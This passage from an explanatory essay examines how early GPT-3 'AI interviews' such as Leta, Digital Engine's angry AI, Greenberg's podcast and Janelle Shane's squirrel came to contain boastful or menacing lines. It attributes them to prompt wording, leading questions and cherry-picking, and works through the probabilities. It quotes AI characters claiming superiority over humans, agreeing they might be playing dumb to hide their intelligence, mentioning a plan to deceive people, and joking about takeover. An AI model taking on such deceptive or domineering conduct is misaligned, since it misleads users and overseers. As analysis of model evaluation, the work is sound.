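The *Leta transcripts* on Thompson's website seem to contain further traces of the hidden prompt. In the first episode, Leta's replies describe its engine as "built by Quickchat on top of the OpenAI API". The API was newer than GPT-3's training text, so someone must have supplied this information. Leta's replies also repeatedly mention that its purpose is to help people learn languages. Thompson rarely asked about that, but it would fit a chatbot intended for language practice.

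Later he used OpenAI's Playground with a prompt he wrote and published. It introduces "an uplifting and practical conversation" with a "brand new, powerful, human-like AI" that is "a nice bot" and "always friendly, kind, and inspiring". According to the prompt, the AI also has "the sum of all knowledge in its brain" and can accurately answer nearly any question. One revision adds that Leta draws on the wisdom of the Dalai Lama and three teachers of self-improvement. A character introduced this way will probably be kind, but the description of its abilities also encourages some boasting.

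Thompson lowered the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 and turned on settings that discourage repetition. He kept the original 2020 model, which he found more creative than the version OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. He also used the word "chatbot" as little as possible, so that GPT-3 would not imitate only the chatbots described in its training data.

He says he left the questions unedited and edited the replies only for where they start and stop and for minor cleanup. He estimates that he re-asked about one question in ten, which he admits is "a bit of 'cherry picking'". From about episode 37, he ended each video with a recording of the text conversation as proof. He cut episode 21 much more heavily. A group of technology specialists questioned Leta for nearly two hours, and the published video lasts 42 minutes.

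### What Leta said about people

The first 44 episodes, numbered 0 to 43, run from April 2021 to 6 January 2022, and their transcripts contain well over a thousand of Leta's replies. Episode 25 mostly repeats earlier clips, and the transcript of episode 21 stops just before the group starts asking questions.

Thompson made the transcripts by running the videos through Otter.ai, a speech recognition program. GPT-3's words therefore went from text to a synthetic voice and back to text. He puts the accuracy at over 90%, which could still leave many wrong words. Somebody has edited the transcripts, because one contains emoji, which speech recognition could not have picked up from the audio. But an apparent error remains in episode 36, where Leta calls itself a silicon-based life form and then mentions its "silicone-based" friends. The exact wording of a reply is therefore a little uncertain,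 though its meaning is usually clear.

In these transcripts, Leta never threatens to harm anyone. In ten of the 44 episodes, it claims to be smarter or more powerful than people, or expects AI to take over their jobs or represent them in government. A few more episodes would count under a looser definition.

| Episode | What Thompson had just said | Leta's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (April 2021) | Asked how much smarter AI is than humans | More than twice as smart, "according to the Turing test" |
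| 3 (April) | Asked how Leta was more powerful than IBM's Watson | Unsure about Watson, but "more powerful than human beings" |
| 4 (May) | Declined to guess Leta's IQ after giving it test questions | "Smarter than the average person" |
| 14 (August) | Asked why Leta felt arrogant | It saw itself as "the best of the best now" |
| 19 (August) | Asked why people would not need to do anything | Anyone with a specific job "will be replaced by an AI" |
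| 27 (October) | Said organisations without AI would be left behind | Many of the jobs left behind involve "not doing much work anyways" |
| 30 (October) | Suggested AI as the most effective political representative | Agreed, then called itself "a representative for all of humanity" |
| 31 (November) | Said their conversations taught and inspired him | Invited him to "try to pass me in an intelligence test" |
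| 36 (December) | Asked what else made Leta different from humans | The only difference is "that we are smarter" |
| 41 (January 2022) | Asked why Leta thought he enjoyed giving it scenarios | Because "I am always right" and have "the power to make things happen" |

Thompson had already proposed the idea in episodes 0, 19 and 30. In episode 3 he asked about power, but only in comparison with another computer. The contempt in episode 27 came from GPT-3. Leta then says that self-driving cars will not put taxi drivers out of work, but will just take over jobs that involve sitting in a car all day and doing nothing.

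The boast in episode 41 almost paraphrases Thompson's published prompt, in which the AI is "powerful" and nearly always accurate. The episode appeared 13 days after one in which Thompson scolded Leta for naming Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman on the moon, although no woman has been there.

He usually welcomed the boasts, and his approval became part of the text that GPT-3 continued. When Leta called itself the best of the best in episode 14, he replied, "Well, you are." Leta agreed and compared itself to Michael Jordan. Leta had said it was excited about the future of its species, so he then asked which species it belonged to. It said it was human. A few questions later it admitted, with some embarrassment, that it was not the best of the best, because its parents weren't.

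Thompson pressed the idea of human obsolescence more than Leta did. In episode 19 he asked whether AI's progress made everything people were doing a complete waste of time, and Leta said it did not. He said that there would be no need for jobs and that hobbies might seem meaningless, and Leta answered that some things would still be of value to humans. He kept asking what people would do all day until Leta said that AI would replace them, but it soon suggested ice cream and a trip to the beach. Thompson also told Leta that he had forgotten to set a stop sequence when using another company's language model, so the model wrote his questions as well as its own answers. "I was being replaced," he said, and Leta expressed doubt that this was possible.

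Leta explicitly reassured people about AI, or spoke warmly of humanity as a whole, in at least six episodes. When Thompson mentioned in episode 9 that films had made some viewers nervous, Leta said, "We will not try to take over the world." In episode 15 it said that its greatest fear was the use of AI for destructive purposes such as warfare, and in episode 22 it called the risk of an AI takeover too remote to worry about. When Thompson asked in episode 37 why people who know right from wrong don't do the right thing, Leta said that humans are fundamentally good, do the right thing most of the time, and all deserve unconditional love.

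More episodes contain boasts than reassurances, but both are rare. Leta spends far more time agreeing with Thompson, thanking him, and giving advice about perfume, road trips or what to say when somebody farts in a yoga class.

Even so, an editor could make an alarming trailer from these episodes without changing a word. In episode 1 Leta says, "I can control their bodies," referring to its football team, as it explains how it plays without a body of its own. In episode 43 it says, "I'm not under their control," about eight-year-old triplets whom Thompson had nicknamed Triple A. In episode 20 Thompson praises one of Leta's sentences as completely new, and Leta replies that AI can make him think in new ways. It adds that, if he chooses to believe it, "I will make you do things that you never thought of doing before."

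The "angry AI" video took its opening from Episode 14, in which Leta offers to tell Thompson something beautiful. It then says that once no trees, clean rivers or fish remain, it will leave "the stage of human history" but will still be all around him, "like a ghost at a feast". When Thompson asks how it is feeling, Leta says, "Great." The lines about trees, rivers and fish closely follow a well-known environmental saying, which normally ends by warning that people cannot eat money. GPT-3 replaced that warning with the lines about leaving history and the ghost.

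### The angry AI of 2022

The best-known angry GPT-3 appeared in the autumn of 2022 on Digital Engine, a YouTube channel about AI and robots. The channel had linked to an interview with GPT-3 as early as 3 April 2021, five days before Leta's first conversation. The titles of its own GPT-3 interviews became more alarming over time, according to LunarCrush's *@digitalengine Digital Engine*, a page that tracks the channel's videos. A title from June 2022 included the words "says it's conscious and experts are starting to agree", one from July included "shows how it would kill 90%", and one from 11 September included "intense AI anger".

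The next video, on 6 October, was *No, this angry AI isn't fake (see comment), w Elon Musk*. It combined interviews with GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, and gave both a Synthesia avatar. According to viewers who quoted it in the comments, the angry AI complained that its creators saw it as "nothing more than a tool to be used", and said that it did not care about the interviewer's opinion and that nothing could change its mind. One viewer joked that the AI sounded like his first wife because it was angry and repeated itself without much detail.

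The AI may not have been the same model as Leta, because the video's description identifies it only as "GPT-3" and OpenAI was offering several versions by then.

Some viewers suspected that the maker had invented the lines. He said he never changed the AI's words, and posted screenshots and a video of the chat, along with a copy of the code. This was a good answer to the accusation of forgery, and much more than the Guardian had published about its eight drafts. He also saved the session so that OpenAI could analyse it.

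However, one viewer asked how "loaded" the interviewer's questions had been and in what context he had asked them. The maker's records partly answer this. On their first page, he marked words that he had given GPT-3 to respond to in his previous video. They came from Elon Musk and from Ameca, a humanoid robot made by Engineered Arts. The previous video was presumably the September one, whose description mentions both names.

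GPT-3's angry replies therefore have to be read together with the material he had given it. He deserves credit for marking those passages in the records, since he could have left them out without changing anything the AI said. The passages also matter for the October interview if it continued the same session, as the shared records suggest, because GPT-3 may then have started the second video with angry text from the first video already in front of it.

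According to the September description, which Lifeboat Foundation reposted, viewers who asked GPT-3 similar questions would usually get similar answers, "with some variation based on settings and prior conversation". The description does not include the number of attempts behind this claim. The exception is also large, because the settings and earlier conversation include almost everything an interviewer controls.

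The maker recommended Thompson's channel to anyone who wanted to see similar interviews. Leta was good evidence that GPT-3 could hold a conversation like the one in the maker's video, but gave little reason to think it was angry. In the 2021 episodes, Leta was sometimes vain and often wrong, but almost always polite.

He wrote that the AI "obviously isn't dangerous" and that GPT-3 was not conscious, and said he had tried to calm viewers with a less threatening avatar, some jokes and a reminder that an AI can't really feel angry. He wanted to draw attention to AI safety and thought that experts who stuck to academic discussion tended to be ignored, but admitted that he was never sure how frightening a video should be. That is a reasonable concern, but his titles conflicted with his disclaimers. Viewers who had seen the June title had reason to think that experts were beginning to accept the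 idea that GPT-3 was conscious.

Thompson and the maker of Digital Engine's "angry AI" video both defended their interviews by saying that they had not changed the AI's words. If so, GPT-3 did produce those replies, but viewers still can't tell what else it would have said. Thompson used a prompt that called for kindness, and he re-asked some questions. The video's maker chose what GPT-3 would respond to and does not say whether he tried other sessions first.

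Both characters described AIs as tools. In December 2021, when Thompson called Leta a pioneer, it modestly replied, with a smiley face, that AIs were "simply another tool in the hands of humanity". Ten months later, the angry AI complained about being a tool.

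## Interviews that published their rules or changed the character

A few less famous pieces better show what GPT-3 would write on another try or in another role. A podcast host limited himself to two completions per question and admitted when he had broken this rule. A blogger kept the interview format but changed the character GPT-3 played. Arram Sabeti, who had made the salty AI op-ed, ran four prompts side by side and published the resulting stories without choosing among them.

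### Greenberg's two-try rule

Clearer Thinking, Spencer Greenberg's podcast about ideas, released *An interview with an A.I* on 1 October 2021. Greenberg typed his questions to GPT-3, and his producer, Josh Castle, voiced its replies.

Greenberg read out his whole prompt at the start of the episode. In it, he says that he is interviewing "the artificial intelligence known as GPT-3", gives the model's number of parameters, and calls the conversation the first long podcast interview with an AI. He describes GPT-3 as "amazingly intelligent" and says it will answer with "a tremendous amount of wisdom". He also labels the first reply as coming from "the extremely advanced artificial intelligence GPT-3". Greenberg said he was steering the model this way because he wanted it to say smart things. The prompt does not mention danger or what the AI thinks of people.

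His rule allowed GPT-3 at most two tries at each reply, and he kept the better one. He usually accepted the first, but "quite often" asked for a second. He admitted to one or two accidental third tries. He also redid one section with a different prompt and assembled the interview from several long pieces. When the AI character began repeating itself, he changed a setting mid-conversation. He told a guest on the same episode that he wanted listeners to hear GPT-3's mistakes and not just the best of 50 responses.

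Someone looking for a particular kind of answer is much more likely to find it with more tries. If one completion in 20 contained a threat, a person looking for threats would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one in two tries, and about a 92% chance in 50. Greenberg was looking for good conversation, so he could have discarded a hostile reply in favour of a friendlier one. He does not describe the replies he rejected.

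In the published interview, the AI character never threatens anyone. When Greenberg asked whether humans should fear artificial intelligence, it said it did not know. When he asked what the considerations were, it said twice that humans should not fear AI. It gave no reason for changing its answer, and Greenberg suspected that it was stuck in a loop. Later he mentioned that some people expect very advanced AI to be hard to control, and the character agreed because such technology is "too complicated".

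It was rudest when it told Greenberg that his questions about the interview itself were boring, and that it minded such questions only when he asked them. Greenberg was ruder, telling it that it was beginning to "suck as a podcast guest".

What the character said about its own intelligence depended on what had just been said. Near the start, Greenberg said that it was only producing words likely to follow his, and it insisted, "I am intelligent." Later he asked it to do its best to beat him in a debate, and it proposed debating whether human-level AI already existed. When he argued that GPT-3 was clearly not as smart as a human, it immediately agreed. He asked how it was dumber than a human, and the first reason it gave was that it was not conscious, being "only a computer algorithm".

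In the second half of the interview, GPT-3 said the opposite, that it was more intelligent than most people. GPT-3 may also have written the question that led to this boast. Castle revealed at the end that after a certain sound effect, GPT-3 had written Greenberg's lines as well as its own. The transcript does not mark the sound effect, but the most likely place for it is just before that question, where Greenberg has two turns in a row. The second turn recites facts from the prompt and calls GPT-3 "a pretty impressive AI".

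The host also changes at this point. Earlier, Greenberg kept telling the character that he did not believe it. Now the host tells it that it is thoughtful and self-aware and understands people better than most people do, and the character replies that it is a unique person with unique experiences. If the sound effect came where it seems to have, GPT-3 wrote both the host's flattery and the character's boast. The character also claimed to have experiences after telling the real Greenberg that it was not conscious.

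Greenberg supplied the idea behind the most sinister exchange with the AI character. After it had said several times that it did not know things, he suggested that it was playing dumb to hide how smart it was from people, and it called this "a reasonable interpretation".

GPT-3 produced a more alarming sentence when Greenberg asked it to impersonate the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer. He asked it to resolve the repugnant conclusion, a puzzle in which an enormous population with lives barely worth living seems better than a smaller, very happy one. GPT-3's Singer replied that we will "have to reduce the total number of people in the world", and explained that he meant lowering the birth rate. If the AI character had said this, a headline could have quoted it without the explanation.

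This Singer also expressed more worry about AI than the AI character did. When asked about the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings, he said that reducing the dangers was in some ways more important than developing the technology. GPT-3 gave each speaker an opinion that a reader might expect, but the label may not explain the whole difference, because the two questions were worded differently and Singer's named an author known for his warnings.

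In the episode's next segment, the human belittled the AI character instead. A blogger called LSUser interviewed GPT-3 as a simulated Elon Musk and told the character that he was less than a dog or an insect, because dogs and insects are real, and that a few keystrokes could erase him. The simulated Musk protested that he had a mind and felt things. LSUser was also much more selective than Greenberg, generating about five extra outputs for each reply, and Castle thought this made the replies better.

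The AI character gave about 80 replies before the probable point of the switch. If those replies were independent, even a true threat rate of nearly 4% would produce no threats about one time in 20. But GPT-3 wrote most of them as continuations of a conversation that was already fairly good-humoured, so the interview is closer to a few long runs than to 80 separate ones.

### The squirrel and the other characters

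In June 2022, soon after Blake Lemoine said publicly that Google's LaMDA was sentient, Janelle Shane published interviews with GPT-3 on her blog, AI Weirdness. She wrote the introductions and the reporter's questions, and GPT-3 wrote the rest, which she did not edit.

In the first introduction, Shane wrote that the interview was with "an advanced AI named GPT-3, who is secretly a squirrel". In the others, Shane kept the advanced AI but made it a tyrannosaur, a former vacuum-cleaner pilot, a sentient Magic 8 Ball (a fortune-telling toy) or the Chicago River.

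GPT-3 accepted all of these. As the squirrel, it said, "I get to run and jump and play all day," and invited doubters to come and see. As the tyrannosaur, it gave almost the same invitation. Shane's reporter asked the tyrannosaur whether it only wanted doubters close enough to eat, and it denied this. The reporter then asked about "the alleged incident last week", and it claimed to know nothing about it.

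Shane made up an incident in which the former vacuum-cleaner pilot had sent a fleet of self-driving trucks down small neighbourhood streets to avoid a crack in the pavement. When her reporter brought it up, the AI didn't deny it and said, "I stand by my decision." When the reporter asked the river how an AI could be older than computer programs, it answered only that researchers at the University of Illinois had created it. Asked how it could be both an AI and a river, it said it lived in a simulated world where it was the Chicago River. It also said it enjoyed the green dye on St Patrick's Day.

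In the squirrel interview, GPT-3 described a squirrel's life in the first person when prompted to, though it was obviously not a squirrel. A statement is evidence for something only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. GPT-3's description of a conscious AI's life, given under a similar prompt, is therefore very weak evidence that it was conscious. This does not prove that GPT-3 lacked consciousness, but it removes one reason to believe it was conscious. An AI character's contempt for people is equally weak evidence that the model had any.

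Science Focus' *If a chatbot became sentient we'd need to care for it* used the squirrel this way, setting it beside LaMDA's statement that "I am, in fact, a person".

Shane expected readers to object that her questions were leading. She replied that interviews with a supposedly conscious AI are leading too, and that GPT-3's training data included many online examples of how people expect such an AI to behave. Her reply is convincing, but her interviews test claims about consciousness better than they test hostility. The tyrannosaur, her most domineering character, says it loves to "make people fear me", but a prompt about a tyrannosaur is enough to explain that. Because every character was still an "advanced AI", the interviews can't show how GPT-3 would have responded without that label.

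Only the Magic 8 Ball brought up machines taking over. The reporter asked for an example of a complicated message it had recently had to convey. It said someone had asked whether AI would surpass human intelligence, and it had worded its answer carefully so that people would not think it was "trying to take over the world". Shane's questions had mentioned neither subject. The answer is a joke and a denial, but it suggests that the word "AI" could introduce the idea of a takeover even when the interviewer was talking about a toy.

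Shane does not say how many times she ran each interview or which version of GPT-3 she used. A version trained to follow instructions may have been especially likely to answer as a squirrel.

Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed that it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and LaMDA answered, "Absolutely." Reed Berkowitz put the same question to GPT-3 but added the word "not" before "sentient". David Chalmers discusses the result in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) as an example of how easily language models can report "pretty much the reverse". Berkowitz and Lemoine used different models, however, so GPT-3's answer does not prove that LaMDA would also have agreed that it was not sentient.

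The magazine Honeysuckle published a comparison that used GPT-3 throughout. The interviewer, a data scientist called Mike in the transcript, first asked GPT-3 for its consent, as he did with human interviewees, and it agreed. But GPT-3 also consented to "paging the mug" and to a request made up mostly of random letters. When Mike repeated the random letters and added that GPT-3 had previously refused, it said no. He reports one answer to each version, so chance could have affected the results, but GPT-3 could not have made a real decision about consent without knowing what it was agreeing to.

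Mike removed the opening prompt from the published interview, so readers can't see how he introduced the speaker. She said she was an AI named Xiao Mina and that her first computer was aboard a Chinese military ship. She claimed to have become self-aware but was friendly throughout. When Mike asked about her biggest concern for AI, she named the environment.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) examines the same problem in newer models and tries to support empirically the idea that they behave as they do "because we told them to". It notes that a machine's own report is the easiest kind of evidence to collect, and predicts that people will therefore rely on it for more than it can support. Shane needed only one sentence and a few questions to get such a report from GPT-3 playing a river.

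### Four prompts, five stories each

Sabeti had picked the best responses for his AI op-ed. In July 2020 he also published *Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, a test in which he didn't pick the best responses. He made up a story title, "They Come From The Earth", and an author, John Vickersonik, and put one of four lines above them. The lines introduced the text as an award-winning short story, a short story, "this short story plz enjoy", or a short story from the fan fiction site fanfiction.net. He expected the quality to decline in that order.

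Sabeti kept the settings the same and printed the first five stories from each prompt, 20 in all. He trimmed some to keep the lengths similar and deleted a few line breaks. Getting 20 stories took 24 tries, because four produced something else, such as a summary of a story or a copyright notice. He does not say which prompts those four came from. Such failures make sense for a model that continues documents, since a title and an author's name can also come before a summary or a copyright notice.

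Sabeti found the differences he had expected. In one of the "award winning" stories, a crowd gathers to see a ship "like pilgrims at an altar". In one from the fanfiction prompt, children find something strange in the dirt and run home to tell their parents, who call in scientists, who explain that the things are cockroaches. He also noticed more spelling and grammatical errors in the fanfiction group. He judged the quality himself, knowing which prompt had produced each story, so his expectations could have influenced him. But he printed all 20 stories, so readers can judge them for themselves.

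The wording he kept constant also had a large effect. The title does not mention monsters, but in at least nine of the 20 openings, aliens or creatures from underground invade, abduct, kill or terrify people, or are about to. A looser count would add a few more, including one in which three monsters come out of a hole beneath a barn. Nobody had asked GPT-3 to be frightening, but it had a slightly ominous title to continue, and many stories with such titles are about invasions.

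On the stricter count, such creatures appear in two of the "award winning" stories, two of the plain ones, four of the "plz enjoy" ones and one of the fanfiction ones. With only five stories per prompt, these counts don't establish that "plz enjoy" produces monsters more often. Even if two prompts produced them equally often, a gap as wide as four to one would occur by chance about one time in five.

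Greenberg and Shane published one version of each conversation. Sabeti repeated his prompts, but none of them included an AI speaker. None of the three ran an AI interview many times and counted the hostile replies, so we can't tell from their work how often GPT-3's AI character was hostile to people. Their work does show that the character's identity and opinions followed the text GPT-3 was given.

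Sabeti warned that GPT-3's failure at a task proves only that the prompt did not work, not that the model can't do the task. By the same reasoning, the mostly polite answers from the AI character in Greenberg's interview do not prove that GPT-3 could not threaten people. Greenberg's prompt had asked for wisdom, and he was willing to try twice.

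## How much selection, staging and wording explain

Spencer Greenberg told his listeners that GPT-3 got at most two tries at each reply, apart from a few lapses. Few others who published an AI character's words gave such a number. In the table below, a threat is a statement that the speaker will do harm, and a boast is a claim to be superior to people or immensely powerful.

| Case | Prompt disclosed | Attempts disclosed | Text edited | Voice or face added | Threat or boast |
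|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabeti, *Are Humans Intelligent?* | Yes | No | Not stated | No | Boast |
| Guardian op-ed | Most of it | Eight drafts | Cut and spliced | No | Neither, but predicts disaster |
| Plaue and Morgan | Yes | No | Not stated | No | Boast |
| Elliott's video | No | No | Not stated | Both | Not known |
| Soslow's Hal and Sophia | Yes | First conversation | No | Both | Neither, by his description |
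| The bots that "know they are bots" | Yes | No | Unclear | Both | Not known |
| Romero's two models | Yes | No | Not stated | No | Boast, and a plan to deceive people |
| Leta, in the *Leta transcripts* | Only the later one | About one question in ten re-asked | Trimmed | Both | Boasts |
| Digital Engine's "angry AI" | Partly | No | No, according to the maker | Both | Neither in the lines viewers quoted |
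| Greenberg, on Clearer Thinking | Yes | Two per reply, with exceptions | Assembled from several pieces | Voice | Boast |
| Shane's squirrel and others | Yes | No | No | No | Neither |

Ten of the eleven makers disclosed at least part of a prompt, but only four said anything definite about their attempts. The Guardian later printed one whole draft, and nobody else in the table seems to have published a rejected reply. Readers could often see how the wording had influenced GPT-3, but they could almost never see what else it had written.

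Judging by the surviving texts and descriptions, none of these pieces contains a threat in the strict sense. The most ominous passages are the Guardian's prediction, the e-flux monologue and the plan to deceive people in Romero's dialogue, all of which appeared as plain text. Staging could make a character seem more alive and may have brought some of the pieces a larger audience, but it came after GPT-3 had written the lines. The lines depended on the wording of the prompt and on how many completions someone looked through.

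### Eight tries or fifty

Suppose again that 5% of the completions of some prompt contain a menacing line. This rate is invented, as are all the others below, because nobody measured the real one. Each completion then has a 95% chance of being harmless. Fresh completions of the same prompt are independent draws, so the chance that n of them include at least one menacing line is

1 − 0.95^n

If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of producing a threatening or belittling output, the chance of getting at least one would be about 34% in eight attempts, the number of drafts the Guardian had, and 92% in 50. If the chance per attempt were 1%, those figures would be 8% and 39%.

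AI companies face the same problem when estimating how often a model will misbehave in front of millions of users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance that at least one of n queries reaches a chosen level of risk, by multiplying together each query's chance of staying below that level and subtracting the product from one. The study took 309 queries, each in 25 paraphrases, and used 30% of the resulting 7,725 to forecast the risk in the rest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) also predicts how risk grows with the number of queries, but its forecasts assume that later queries resemble the earlier ones. An interviewer who rewords her prompt until the AI character turns nasty breaks that assumption, and will probably get a menacing reply sooner than the formula predicts.

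Repeated attempts also make a menacing text weaker evidence about the model. A mild model might produce a menacing line in 5% of completions and a nasty one in 50%. If someone tries once and gets a menacing line, that result is ten times as likely with the nasty model. If he tries eight times and reports only that he got at least one, it is about three times as likely. After 50 tries, both models would very probably have produced one, so his report hardly helps a reader tell them apart.

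*Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) describes a better procedure. The researchers built a version of GPT-3 that imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett and collected four answers to each question without cherry-picking. Experts on Dennett's work still frequently mistook the model's answers for his. Answers collected this way are much better evidence of what the model usually wrote than one brilliant paragraph.

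The same approach would have worked for AI interviews. If 5% of the replies to a prompt were menacing, running it 400 times and counting those replies would have measured the rate to within about two percentage points. OpenAI has since retired the original GPT-3, so outsiders can no longer run this test on it.

### A thousand honest interviewers

Jack Soslow said he published the first conversation he generated and did not edit the text. If so, he did not pick it from dozens of conversations, but selection by other people is still possible.

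Suppose each GPT-3 reply has a 0.5% chance of containing a menacing line, and 1,000 people each publish their first interview of 20 replies, unedited. The chance that an interview contains at least one such line is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%, so about 95 of the interviews will have one. If half of those 95 spread widely but only 1% of the other 905 do, about 48 menacing interviews and nine harmless ones will be in wide circulation. Someone who sees only these will find menace in about five interviews out of six, even though GPT-3 produced it in one reply out of 200 and every interviewer can truthfully say "first try, unedited".

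The calculation assumes that the replies were independent, but GPT-3 wrote each one as a continuation of the last, so menacing lines would tend to cluster. A thousand interviews contain 20,000 replies, so a rate of 0.5% gives an average of 100 menacing lines. If each hostile interview had four of them, only about 25 interviews would be hostile instead of 95, but each would be much more striking and presumably more likely to spread.

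Many interviews were not menacing. One funny example is *AI Chatbot, part 2* (2021), from the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, in which the human complains that the AI has mentioned a paper by Noam Chomsky that does not seem to exist. The AI replies that it heard about the paper when it met people from OpenAI at an academic conference. When the human accuses it of making up the people and the meeting too, it insists that it doesn't make things up. One reader found it "charming but indifferent to facts" and wondered whether it had considered politics.

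People also chose which whole conversations to publish. In *Kermit's Dreams*, the philosopher Leib (2022) says he held about 100 dialogues with a GPT-3 character called Sophie between December 2020 and January 2022, and put 65 of them in a book. Most interviewers did not give both numbers.

Others then collected the outputs that people had shared. *Collection of GPT-3 results* (Kaj_Sotala, 2020) directed readers of the forum LessWrong to a Twitter thread of examples on 18 July, only five weeks after OpenAI opened the API. An output that reached readers this way could have been selected twice, by the person who posted it and by the collector. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten made this point about a GPT-3 story quoted there, calling it "doubly selected". A news report about an interview can add a third selection, as when Sky News Australia built its story on one line of the op-ed.

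The "Best Of" setting might have selected even a "first try" from several completions. It showed only the most probable one, so it was an unlikely source of threats. Commenters on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3* noted that ranking n completions would cost n times as much, and doubted it was worth the money for creative uses.

### Choosing one reply at a time

Even an interviewer who picks one of two replies at each of 20 turns is choosing among 2^20 possible conversations, or about a million. She steers the conversation one reply at a time, and most of the alternatives are never generated, because GPT-3 writes each new pair of replies only after she has chosen from the previous pair.

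Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, treated GPT-3's possible continuations of a text as a branching tree and built a writing tool for exploring it. They found that branching worked poorly where GPT-3 gave one token a probability above 99%, because any alternative made little sense. Choices mattered where the probabilities were more evenly spread. With an interface that made new continuations easy to generate, a person could produce coherent and interesting passages "through curation alone".

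Since every kept line becomes part of the next prompt, small preferences add up. Take another invented example, in which a reply is sinister 10% of the time after a harmless reply and 40% of the time after a sinister one. If nobody interferes, the share of sinister replies, s, settles where

s = 0.1(1 − s) + 0.4s

which gives s = 1/7, or about 14%. Now let the interviewer generate two replies at every turn and keep the more sinister. The 10% becomes 1 − 0.9², or 19%, the 40% becomes 1 − 0.6², or 64%, and the share of sinister replies rises to about 35%. If she always keeps the milder reply instead, a sinister one gets through only when both are sinister, and the share falls to about 1%.

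Two interviewers could use the same model and prompt, write none of the AI's words, and choose each reply from no more than two tries, yet publish very different interviews. If one favored sinister replies and the other avoided them, the AI could seem sinister in every third reply of the first interview and hardly ever in the second. A limit of two tries therefore restrains selection less than it seems to.

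Some GPT-3 users tried to report how much selection they had done. According to commenters on Astral Codex Ten, a writer known as Janus usually published the number of "bits of selection" behind a text. Picking one of two options counts as one bit, one of four as two bits, and one of eight as three. Choosing between two replies 20 times therefore adds up to 20 bits, while publishing the best of eight complete drafts takes only three. The Guardian's editors made many more choices than choosing one complete draft would have required, because they picked out parts of drafts.

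One commenter objected that the count could leave out abandoned branches. If a writer likes an early result, looks through hundreds of alternatives, finds nothing better and goes back to it, counting only the choices that led to the published text would make it look almost unselected. Another commenter replied that Janus's figure did describe the process. Whoever was right about Janus, the objection is sound, because a writer who would have published a better alternative has chosen from all of them.

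### Leading questions and the "AI overlords"

Selecting from more replies increases the chance of finding a menacing line, while wording changes how likely one is in each reply. If 0.5% of replies contained such a line, a 20-reply interview would have about a one in ten chance of including at least one. If leading questions raised the rate to 5%, the chance would be 64%. At the 0.5% rate, an interviewer would need about 205 replies, or roughly ten interviews, to have the same chance.

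A leading question contains or assumes its own answer. It can influence a human witness who wants to be agreeable, but it affected GPT-3 more directly because the question was part of the text the model was continuing.

In spring 2021 James Daus, a computer science student at Colgate University, talked to GPT-3 for an assignment in a writing workshop. Colgate's *A real interaction with an artificial being* (2022) prints the result, which has almost 60 replies by GPT-3. Daus said he made "no edits at all" to the replies but was "more of a curator" who made a sensible story from them.

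He also added staging, but only in the written story. At 2:14 a.m., in a quiet apartment, the character James enters a command to run "gpt-3.exe", and he suspends the program when his roommate comes out for a glass of water. When James says he will be back later, the program answers, "I'll be waiting." In reality, nothing was running between questions for him to suspend.

Halfway through, GPT-3 said that "we are all family". Daus asked whether "we" meant GPT-3 and humans, or GPT-3 and "the rest of the soon-to-be AI overlords". The words "the rest of" already cast GPT-3 as an overlord, so it could easily have answered in that role. Instead, it replied, "The whole of the internet." When Daus asked about people who weren't on the internet, it first asked who they were, then promised to help them connect. Its replies didn't take up the threat, though a trailer could make the lines about overlords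 and the whole of the internet sound sinister.

Daus's questions about pain had more effect. Each treated the previous answer as true, and GPT-3 supplied the next detail. The AI character said that nobody had hurt it but that it had been hurt, and then that it "was once destroyed". Daus asked what that felt like, and it described drowning in white noise. He asked when it felt this way, and it said whenever a researcher asked a question it couldn't answer. When he concluded that he must be doing this to it too, it agreed.

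The AI character was less agreeable about its own abilities. When told that it was smarter than any of us, it replied, "Somehow, I doubt that." It had boasted earlier, but only after Daus called it helpless. It then claimed it could beat him at chess, Jeopardy and even tic-tac-toe. When Daus pointed out that he could always force a draw at tic-tac-toe, it said it would beat him anyway.

Leading questions therefore made some answers more likely without guaranteeing them. The overlord exchange is weak evidence even that GPT-3 would usually decline the title, because Daus does not say how many replies he left out. He may have kept the first answer, or discarded one that spoiled the story by having GPT-3 accept the title. Asking the same question 50 times from the same point in the conversation would have shown how often it accepted.

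### What selection could not create

Someone alarmed by the hostile interviews can rightly reply that an editor can only select lines the model wrote. If GPT-3 never wrote menacing lines, the formula gives a zero chance of finding one, however many drafts the editor had.

Selection can make a rare kind of line look common, but only if the line is frequent enough for somebody to come across it. If a menacing line appeared in one reply out of a million, the 1,000 interviewers, with 20,000 replies between them, would have only a 2% chance of getting even one. GPT-3 gave every token some probability, so no sentence was strictly impossible, but many were far too improbable for anyone to find.

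Selection also poorly explains some of the boasts. Alan Thompson re-asked few of his questions, yet Leta boasted in ten of the transcribed episodes. Thompson and his later prompt often encouraged the boasting, so wording explains more of it than selection does.

The same transcripts contain no threats in well over a thousand replies. If the replies had been independent and unselected, a true threat rate of 0.3% would have produced no threats in a thousand replies only about 5% of the time. The replies were selected and not independent, so the real upper limit on the threat rate is higher than 0.3%, and it applies only to a character whose prompts asked for politeness or kindness.

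The prompt's wording and the selection of text both partly explain the Guardian's line about destroying humankind, and nobody can tell how much each contributed without the drafts. But there were only eight drafts to choose from. If such lines had appeared in only one draft in a thousand, the chance of finding one among eight would have been less than 1%, so they were probably much more common with that prompt.

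The rate also depended on who was supposed to be speaking. Plaue and Morgan did not ask for omniscience in the two questions they used, and nobody had mentioned a takeover to Shane's Magic 8 Ball before it joked about one. Selection may have helped both lines reach readers, but it can't explain why GPT-3 produced them when the prompt introduced the speaker as an AI.

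## Why a character labelled "AI" drew on hostile machines

GPT-3 learned how an AI talks from text that people had written by 2019, when hardly anybody had met a machine that could converse as GPT-3 did in these interviews. That text very probably included plot summaries of *2001* and *The Terminator*, reports of Stephen Hawking's warning, advertisements for customer-service chatbots, and years of argument about whether superhuman machines would wipe people out. The usual explanation for the hostile lines is that GPT-3, given the label "AI:", wrote lines for the kind of AI character that this text made probable. The explanation fits most of the interviews, but for years the only evidence for it was examples. The first controlled test, in which researchers changed the text about AI in a model's training data, was published in 2026, and the results since then support the explanation only in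 part.

### A name in place of instructions

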